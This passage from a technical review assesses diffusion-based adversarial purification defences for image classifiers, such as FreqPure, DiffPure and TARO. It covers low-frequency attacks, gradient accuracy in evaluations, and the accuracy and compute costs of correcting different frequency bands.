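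These corrections matter for FreqPure's results because Pei and colleagues computed gradients with Lee and Kim's surrogate process, which also produced the earlier GDMP figure of 24.53%. Exact gradients lowered that figure by five percentage points. If FreqPure behaves similarly, its PGD accuracy of 59.39% is somewhat too high because of approximate gradients, and could fall much further under repeated purification.

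### Low-frequency attacks and majority voting

Kassis and colleagues attribute the robustness that remains under majority voting to the purifier's randomness. An ordinary attack makes pixels differ sharply from their neighbours, and the added noise hides these changes in most runs. They therefore tested perturbations that vary smoothly across the image. The 1/f² model also predicts that smooth perturbations survive purification better, because denoising weakens low frequencies far less than high ones.

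The smooth perturbations defeated the vote almost completely. On 256 CIFAR-10 pictures, with 128 purifications per vote, DiffPure was 2.73% accurate with one WideResNet and 3.13% accurate with a larger one. On ImageNet, with eight purifications per vote, its accuracy was 0.00% with all three classifiers. GDMP's accuracy never exceeded 0.39%. Without an attack, these systems were 72% to 93% accurate. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did not help, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.78%.

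Kassis and colleagues limited these perturbations differently from most other tests. They capped LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look by comparing their features inside an image network, rather than the change to each pixel. They set the cap at 0.05, a value that earlier work had found to be imperceptible. This is a reasonable choice, since a real attacker cares about whether the change is noticed, not about its ℓ∞ norm.

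The LPIPS limit makes the results hard to compare with others. Kassis and colleagues argue that smooth changes can be larger before they become noticeable, so their perturbations may well exceed 8/255. If they do, the fall from 39.45% to about 3% reflects at least two differences, the frequency of the perturbation and its size. Comparing the 3% with FreqPure's 59.39% also doesn't show which purifier is better. Separating the two causes would require testing smooth perturbations within 8/255, or fine-grained ones under the same LPIPS limit.

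A partial comparison suggests that frequency may not be the main cause. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) developed PGDTransfer, a simple PGD-style attack that computes each perturbation on a stand-in diffusion purifier. They then tested the perturbations on purifiers the attacker had never accessed. With a perturbation limit of 4/255 on ImageNet-type pictures, PGDTransfer's perturbations had an LPIPS distance of 0.0258, so they limited the DiffBreak attack to the same distance. Against DiffPure, PGDTransfer succeeded on 63.6% of pictures and DiffBreak on 53.0%. Averaged over eight purifiers and an undefended classifier, the figures were 80.4% and 58.1%.

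At equal LPIPS, the DiffBreak attack was weaker than one with an ordinary ℓ∞ limit. But Wang and colleagues give an LPIPS limit for their version and don't mention smooth perturbations, so it may not be the low-frequency variant. Their limit was also about half the original attack's. In addition, an attack that transfers well isn't necessarily the best one when the attacker has full access to the target.

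### The reply from optimisation-based purifiers

Wesego and Rooshenas, who designed TARO, ran a DiffBreak-style low-frequency attack on four CIFAR-10 purifiers, two of which, AAOpt and TARO-2-AA, adjust the picture step by step. They also computed perturbations on DiffPure and gave the perturbed pictures to the other purifiers. The table shows robust accuracy in percent.

| Purifier | Attack computed on this purifier | Attack computed on DiffPure |
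|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 0.0 | – |
| DiffPure | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AAOpt | 85.41 | 93.2 |
| TARO-2-AA | 90.10 | 94.7 |

The direct test used only 64 pictures in each of three trials, but that is enough to distinguish 90% accuracy from zero. With 64 pictures, the 95% interval for TARO-2-AA runs from roughly 80% to 95%, while a score of zero is compatible with a true accuracy of at most about 6%. The sample is too small to rank the two defences that withstood the attack. Over all three trials, TARO-2-AA's lead was nine correct answers out of 192, which could be due to chance.

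A more serious doubt is whether the attack was strong enough. Wesego and Rooshenas don't specify whether it used complete gradients through all of the purifier's rounds. Their own corrected test of CLIPure had shown how much this matters. The attack also averaged 20 random runs per gradient, compared with 128 in the original CIFAR-10 tests.

The high accuracy is a reason for caution. TARO-2-AA is about 93% accurate on clean pictures, so it lost only two or three percentage points to an attack that completely defeated DiffPure. AutoAttack with complete gradients, which has to stay within an ordinary norm limit, lowered its accuracy further, to 87.50%. Either low-frequency perturbations are almost harmless to this purifier, or the first attack did not find effective ones.

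The second column of the table gives some support to the first possibility. Incomplete gradients through TARO cannot explain these results, because the attacker used gradients only through DiffPure. If the perturbations could survive any purifier and fool the classifier, TARO-2-AA and AAOpt should have failed too. They corrected nearly all of the pictures, which suggests that the perturbations depended on how DiffPure in particular responds to its input. These results provide little evidence about perturbations designed for TARO.

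Even if the numbers hold up, they are weak evidence for treating several bands at once, because AAOpt uses a single noise level and did almost as well. The two defences that withstood the attack both use AAOpt's model of perturbations. The paper reports no low-frequency test of plain TARO, which lacks that model, or of the version with the consistency term.

### Why simple filters are easy to attack through

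Blurring and JPEG compression fail for the simpler reason that BPDA can closely approximate them as the identity. When Wang and colleagues mapped how different purifiers change an unattacked picture, filters and JPEG left its structure mostly intact. Diffusion purifiers made larger, structured changes, so the identity is a poor approximation for them.

The mathematics is easy to check for a filter that multiplies each frequency by a gain h between 0 and 1. Let G be the transform of the classifier's gradient at the filtered picture. An attacker who ignores the filter changes the picture in proportion to G, and to first order the loss rises in proportion to

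Σ h(u, v) · |G(u, v)|².

No term in this sum is negative, so the attack makes progress as long as the filter passes any frequency to which the classifier responds. If the filter removes half of the gradient's energy and leaves the rest unchanged, an attacker who ignores the filter still achieves 71% of the increase that exact gradients would give under an ℓ2 limit.

In Wang and colleagues' transfer tests, BPDA with EOT succeeded on 77.6% of pictures against a 5 × 5 averaging filter and 54.2% against JPEG, but on only 15.8% against DiffPure. DiffPure is still not safe, since PGDTransfer, which uses gradients through a short diffusion process, succeeded against it on 63.6%. Success depended heavily on the process used to compute the perturbations. When Wang and colleagues used the averaging filter instead, the perturbations succeeded against DiffPure on only 7.4% of pictures.

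A purifier that changes only high frequencies copies the rest of the input, much as a simple filter would. FreqPure passes the amplitude in its preserved band with a gain of exactly 1 and no randomness. An attacker therefore knows what amplitude will reach the corrected estimate at each step, but not how the regenerated detail will combine with it.

### Perturbations designed to survive filtering

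The clearest test of an attacker moving into a preserved band comes from radio engineering. In *Dual-Domain Constraints*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025) considered a sender who wants to stop an eavesdropper's neural network from recognising how a signal encodes its data. The eavesdropper first applies a band-pass filter, which removes everything outside the signal's frequencies. The sender can estimate that bandwidth and confine an adversarial perturbation to it. The table shows the share of signals for which the perturbation changed the network's answer.

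| Attack | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 91.88% | 41.08% |
| PGD | 97.65% | 44.62% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.01% | 45.26% |
| Minimal-power attack | 92.55% | 44.07% |
| Attack confined to the signal's band | 92.84% | 90.17% |

The restriction lowered the attack's success rate by about five points relative to PGD when there was no filter, but more than doubled it when there was one. The attacker did not need to guess the filter exactly. With three other filter designs and wider bandwidths, the success rate stayed between 87.90% and 90.17%.

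The decibel figures Wen and colleagues report imply that the filter reduced the PGD perturbation's energy, relative to the signal's, by only about 27%, yet PGD's success rate fell by more than half. A filter can therefore look effective against ordinary attacks while most of the perturbation still gets through. The attacker only had to make better use of the frequencies the filter already let through. Unlike a diffusion model, a radio filter does not regenerate the missing frequencies, so the result is clearer evidence that a preserved band is a weakness than it is of how robust FreqPure would be.

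People who add perturbations to their photographs to protect them from image generators face a similar problem, because social-media sites compress uploads. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) included an approximation of JPEG when computing the perturbation, which moved the perturbation's energy into the low and middle frequencies that JPEG keeps. Its survival rose from about 35% to 91.3% on a measure that combines the direction and size of what remains after compression.

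Fardin and colleagues' results are weak evidence that the protection itself improved. They used four face pictures and did not test whether an image generator could still learn the faces. They instead measured a diffusion model's denoising error, which their method directly maximises and the comparison method does not. The largest advantage came at the highest JPEG quality setting, where surviving compression matters least. A drafting note to fill in the exact numbers remains under the main table. The paper also claims to be the first to optimise perturbations through a differentiable version of JPEG, although Shin and Song did something very similar in 2017.

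*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) describes AntiPure, a protective perturbation method that instead strengthens high frequencies to survive diffusion purification. The reasoning is that a diffusion model reproduces broad shapes consistently but has weaker control over fine detail, so an attacker can push the fine detail of its output further from that of a natural picture. If that is right, an attacker facing FreqPure can either alter the waves that FreqPure copies or influence the detail that the diffusion model generates around them.

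### FreqPure and MANI-Pure

Pei et al. and Huang et al. (MANI-Pure) describe their attacks as adaptive, but none of the attacks they list specifically targets the low frequencies that their purifiers keep.

In principle this shouldn't matter, because an unrestricted attack can use the low frequencies if they work best, but an attack with few steps and noisy gradients may not find them. On Sharma and colleagues' adversarially trained ImageNet network, the low-frequency restriction helped a one-step attack but not a ten-step attack, which had enough steps to succeed without it. MANI-Pure's figures are more likely to be affected by this problem than FreqPure's, because they come from a much shorter PGD attack.

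The CLIPure results give another reason to doubt the MANI-Pure evaluation. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, CLIPure kept 90.04% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but Wesego and Rooshenas reduced its accuracy to 0.0% with corrected gradients, using the same attack and budget. MANI-Pure does not have CLIPure's particular fault, but an evaluation that missed this failure is not strong evidence that MANI-Pure is robust.

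The model picture gives an idea of what an attack on the preserved band could do. A perturbation with a flat spectrum at 8/255 changes the amplitude of the coarsest wave by about 1.8%. If the attacker instead spends the whole budget on a single wave with a peak of 8/255, its Fourier amplitude in a 32 × 32 picture is

16 × 8/255 ≈ 0.50.

The picture's amplitude at f = 1 is about 1.76, so the attacker can change it by up to 29%. A perturbation of the same size can instead shift the wave's phase by up to 17 degrees. If FreqPure's tolerance is in radians, it lets the diffusion model move the phase back by at most about 11 degrees, so at least 5 degrees of a 17-degree shift would remain. The measurements behind FreqPure don't cover this case, because they come from attacks on classifiers alone, where the attacker had no reason to concentrate on a few waves.

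It is less clear whether such changes would fool the classifier. Pei and colleagues protected ordinary convolutional networks, which seem fairly insensitive at the lowest frequencies on CIFAR-10, so a transformer or an adversarially trained network would be a harder test of the defence. One could test this by running PGD through FreqPure with the perturbation confined to the preserved coefficients, and comparing it with unrestricted PGD at the same budget. If the confined attack succeeds more often, the published robust accuracy is too high. If it has almost no effect, Pei and colleagues chose a safe band for that classifier.

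### What correcting every band would change

Purifying multiple frequency bands would at best narrow this gap. DiffPure copies no band from the input, yet a low-frequency attack still reduced its accuracy to about 3% or less. FACE, which processes both low and high frequencies, also failed once the attacker could compute gradients through it. Correcting every band is therefore not enough, because an attacker can compute how the correction will respond and design the attack accordingly.

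Correcting the low band removes one of the attacker's advantages, because a coarse wave no longer reliably reaches the classifier unchanged. The attacker has to work through a random, nonlinear network, which takes more computation and may require a larger perturbation. How much larger is unknown, because no published comparison described here tests FreqPure and a multi-band purifier against the same low-frequency attack, with the same ℓ∞ limit, complete gradients and a majority vote. AAOpt and TARO-2-AA are the most promising candidates for such a test.

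## What it costs to alter low frequencies

A purifier that corrects low frequencies has to replace part of the input with a guess, and a bad guess about broad shapes can change what the picture shows. If a diffusion model redraws a cat's fur, the result is usually still a cat, but if it rearranges the large light and dark areas, the result may be something else. A faint perturbation typically changes the strong low-frequency components by only a few percent, so correcting them creates a large risk of changing what the image shows in order to remove a small error. This is the best objection to multi-band purification, and how serious it is depends on the dataset.

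### How much networks need the low frequencies

Maiya and colleagues divided the 64 DCT frequencies into four equal bands. For each band and dataset, they trained nine networks, each time deleting a different share of the band's frequencies at random from the training pictures, and then tested the networks on ordinary pictures. Deleting 90% of the lowest band reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest band made little or no difference on the two larger datasets.

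The ImageNet result supports the objection, but the CIFAR-10 result weakens it. The lowest band holds most of a CIFAR-10 picture's power, yet networks could learn the classes almost as well without it. Most tests of FreqPure and TARO use CIFAR-10, where altering low frequencies should do the least harm to classification.

These figures may understate the harm a purifier does by altering low frequencies. A purifier usually protects a network trained on complete images, which may rely on low frequencies even where another network could have learned to do without them. The deletion also left 10% of the band in place, and if the deleted frequencies varied from image to image, the networks saw every frequency some of the time.

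In another experiment, Maiya and colleagues changed the perturbations used in adversarial training. A weight λ set the balance between low and high frequencies:

δ = λ · α · sgn(∇L_low) + (1 − λ) · α · sgn(∇L_high).

Here α is the step size, and the two gradients contain only the lower and upper halves of the DCT frequencies, respectively. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, emphasizing low frequencies more made the networks more robust but less accurate on clean images. On ImageNet, however, robustness fell steeply at λ = 0.9. Maiya and colleagues attribute this to neglecting frequencies 32 to 48, just above the dividing line. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then dropped sharply, because high frequencies matter more there.

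Natural images differ from one another in their low frequencies, so a network that learns to ignore low-frequency changes loses some of the information in them. A purifier that smooths these changes away also loses information. However, a purifier can try to estimate the original low frequencies, so it could lose less.

### Why more noise helps and then hurts

The table repeats the ImageNet accuracies that Pei and colleagues list for DiffPure at three stopping times t*. The second column gives the frequency above which the noise is stronger than the picture, estimated with the 1/f² model for a picture 256 pixels wide.

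| t* | Noise dominates above (cycles per side) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 31 | 73.96% | 40.63% | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 18 | 72.85% | 48.24% | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 11 | 61.71% | 41.67% | 0.68 |

An attacked picture gets the right label only if the noise masks the perturbation and the purified picture still shows the same object. The last column roughly separates these two conditions. When the noise level rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the share of clean accuracy that survives the attack rises by 11 percentage points, while clean accuracy falls by one. From 0.3 to 0.4, the share rises by about one point and clean accuracy falls by 11. This second increase lowers robust accuracy because the extra noise masks little more of the perturbation but destroys much more of the picture.

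Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, call this loss of identity "purification error". They illustrate it with data that cluster around 1 and −1. If a purifier adds noise with standard deviation σ to a value of 1, then moves the result to the cluster on the same side of zero, it picks the wrong cluster with probability Φ(−1/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That probability is 2% at σ = 0.5, 16% at σ = 1 and 31% at σ = 2. The risk stays small at first, then grows quickly, as the loss of clean accuracy does in the table.

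For pictures, the risk depends on how far apart the classes are. Classes with different broad shapes are far apart because coarse waves are strong, but two breeds of dog may differ mainly in weaker, finer waves. So noise should make two breeds hard to tell apart well before it does the same for a dog and a boat. When t* rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the noise overwhelms waves that repeat roughly 11 to 18 times across the picture, which carry outlines and coarse texture. DiffPure's falling accuracy is therefore only weak evidence about the effect of altering the much lower frequencies that FreqPure keeps.

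### What FreqPure gains from a few coefficients

Pei and colleagues tested FreqPure's amplitude exchange and phase projection separately, using WideResNet-28-10 and AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Components | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.79% | 71.68% |
| Amplitude only | 89.07% | 77.35% |
| Phase only | 91.41% | 76.17% |
| Both | 92.19% | 77.35% |

Preserving the low frequencies raised clean accuracy by only 0.40 points, or about two pictures out of 512, which suggests that regenerating them did not often change the classifier's answer. Robust accuracy rose by 5.67 points, or about 29 pictures. In the MANI-Pure tests with CLIP, FreqPure's step raised clean accuracy by more than five points, but the purifier alone scored only 86.52%. Preserving low frequencies seems to improve clean accuracy mainly when the underlying purifier damages clean pictures.

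The gain in robustness has at least two possible explanations. An attacked picture may push the diffusion model towards another class, and the preserved frequencies then limit how far the model can move its output. Or the extra operations may have made the attacker's approximate gradients less accurate. Repeating the comparison with exact gradients would help distinguish these explanations.

The phase component alone added 4.49 points, although at the best settings it restricts only four separate phase values per colour channel, which determine where the broadest light and dark areas lie. FreqPure lets these values vary because attacks disturb them too, so it gained most of the benefit without treating them as clean.

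The amplitude-only row may contain a transcription error. Its robust accuracy matches the full method's to two decimal places, and its clean accuracy is identical to the full method's robust accuracy under BPDA, though this could be a coincidence. If the figures are right, copying amplitudes alone lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points, and adding the phase component restored it.

The size of the preserved region also matters. FreqPure works best with a radius of 3 for amplitude and 2 for phase. Small changes to these radii alter the method substantially because they change how many coefficients it copies: 25 at an amplitude radius of 3, 45 at 4, and 69 at 5. The best radii also depend on the attack, and tuning against one that concentrates on low frequencies would probably favour smaller radii.

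### The cost of losing fine detail

Removing high frequencies also discards fine detail that helps to identify objects. Bu compared two ways of suppressing high frequencies in adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10. The frequency regularisation method of Huang and Tao's group, which filters the input, reached at most 81.09% accuracy on clean pictures and 54.35% under AutoAttack. Bu's module, which filters the network's intermediate features, reached 85.15% and 55.18%. Bu attributes the first method's lower clean accuracy to filtering the input, which removes detail before the early layers can use it.

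Filtering the features still trades some clean accuracy for robustness. In a test with ResNet-18, Bu lowered the filter's cut-off setting to a quarter of its highest value. Clean accuracy fell from 82.56% to 80.32%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 49.08% to 50.13%.

Those networks were trained with the filter in place, but a purifier usually protects a classifier trained without it. An ordinary ResNet-18 loses about half its accuracy when a filter keeps only the central quarter of the Fourier plane. This is a good reason to regenerate fine detail instead of deleting it.

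Regeneration can also lose too much of the original image. When Wesego and Rooshenas gave TARO-2's coarse and fine estimates equal weight (γ = 0.5), clean accuracy was 82.28%, compared with 93.09% at γ = 1.5. In the 1/f² model, the first round of purification with equal weighting keeps 98% of a wave that repeats once across a CIFAR-10 picture, but only 52% of one that repeats eight times. This suggests that most of the 11-point loss came from altering middle and high frequencies, so the loss is weak evidence of how much altering the lowest frequencies lowers accuracy.

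### Computing time

Working with separate frequency bands adds little time. The Fourier transform of a picture with n pixels takes on the order of n log n operations. Huang and colleagues, who designed MANI-Pure, describe this as negligible compared with the diffusion network's computation. The delay from purification depends mainly on how many times that network runs. Nguyen and colleagues timed four purifiers on 256 × 256 ImageNet pictures, using one H100 GPU.

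| Purifier | Steps | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 100 | 4.13 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier, one run | 200 | 15.88 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier, eight runs | 620 | 46.98 |
| NADD | 29 | 1.08 |

Nguyen and colleagues claim a 47-fold speed-up, but based on these times, the speed-up is about 43-fold over the slowest purifier and less than fourfold over DiffPure. Even NADD would noticeably delay a service that has to answer immediately.

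Using several noise levels takes only moderately longer than using one. An A100 GPU ran five steps on 128 CIFAR-10 pictures in 1.38 seconds with TARO-2, 1.45 with TARO-2-AA and 1.05 with AAOpt, which uses a single noise level. Wesego and Rooshenas's main tests used 20 steps and 20 random samples per picture in the defence. If time grows in proportion, TARO-2 and TARO-2-AA would each take roughly 0.9 seconds per 32 × 32 picture at those settings.

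Slow purifiers are also harder to test. An attack with 20 steps and 20 purifications per gradient needs 400 purifications per picture. At DiffPure's speed on ImageNet, running them one after another would take nearly 28 minutes per picture, or about ten days for 512 pictures, not counting the time to compute gradients. Researchers therefore often attack fewer pictures or approximate the gradients. NADD's shorter process allowed Nguyen and colleagues to compute full gradients.

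### Compromise designs

NADD limits how far the purified picture can move from the input. It adds much more noise than DiffPure, then pulls the reverse process towards a target near the input x′:

target = x′ + r · v / ‖v‖.

The vector v points in a random direction, and r is a random distance between a minimum and a maximum. The maximum is meant to preserve the object's identity. Nguyen and colleagues add the minimum because they think guidance that pulls the picture too close to an attacked input restores the perturbation. The pull weakens as the noise decreases and stops before the end, so the diffusion model completes the last steps without guidance. On ImageNet, NADD kept 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, 2.07 points above the best earlier method in their comparison.

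The minimum distance probably adds less robustness than its designers hope. A 256 × 256 colour picture has 196,608 values, and in that many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the perturbation. The target therefore contains nearly the whole perturbation, plus some random noise. Their theorem is also much weaker for the minimum than for the maximum. With 29 steps, it guarantees only about a 0.7% probability that the picture stays beyond the minimum distance. The heavy noise and the unguided final steps are more plausible sources of NADD's robustness.

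MANI-Pure instead estimates the likely damage to a frequency band from how weak that band is in the attacked picture. Adding its noise scheme to four purifiers raised their clean accuracy by about one to four points. However, the equations do not hold the total amount of noise constant, so part of the gain may come from adding less noise overall.

A band's low amplitude is also a poor estimate of the damage, because almost all photographs have low amplitudes at high frequencies, attacked or not. The estimate can even move in the wrong direction, since a perturbation that raises a band's average amplitude by 10% lowers the band's weight by about 16% at γ = 1.8. An attack on the strong, low-frequency bands would hardly change the weights.

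A purifier can also regenerate the whole picture using the input as a guide, but its designer must then decide how closely the result should follow the input. *NAPPure* (2025) describes a purifier for attacks such as blur, which are not simply added to the picture. One setting controls how closely the result must match the input. Values below 1 over-smoothed the result and lost content, while values above 10 kept it too close to the attacked picture and introduced new noise.

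A natural extension of FreqPure would give the amplitudes a tolerance, as it already does for the phases. In the 32 × 32 model picture, a tolerance of 5% would let the diffusion model undo most of the amplitude change from an 8/255 perturbation spread evenly over all frequencies. But an attacker who concentrates a perturbation of the same size on the coarsest wave can change its amplitude by up to 29%, and a tolerance that wide would give the diffusion model considerable freedom to redraw the broad shapes.
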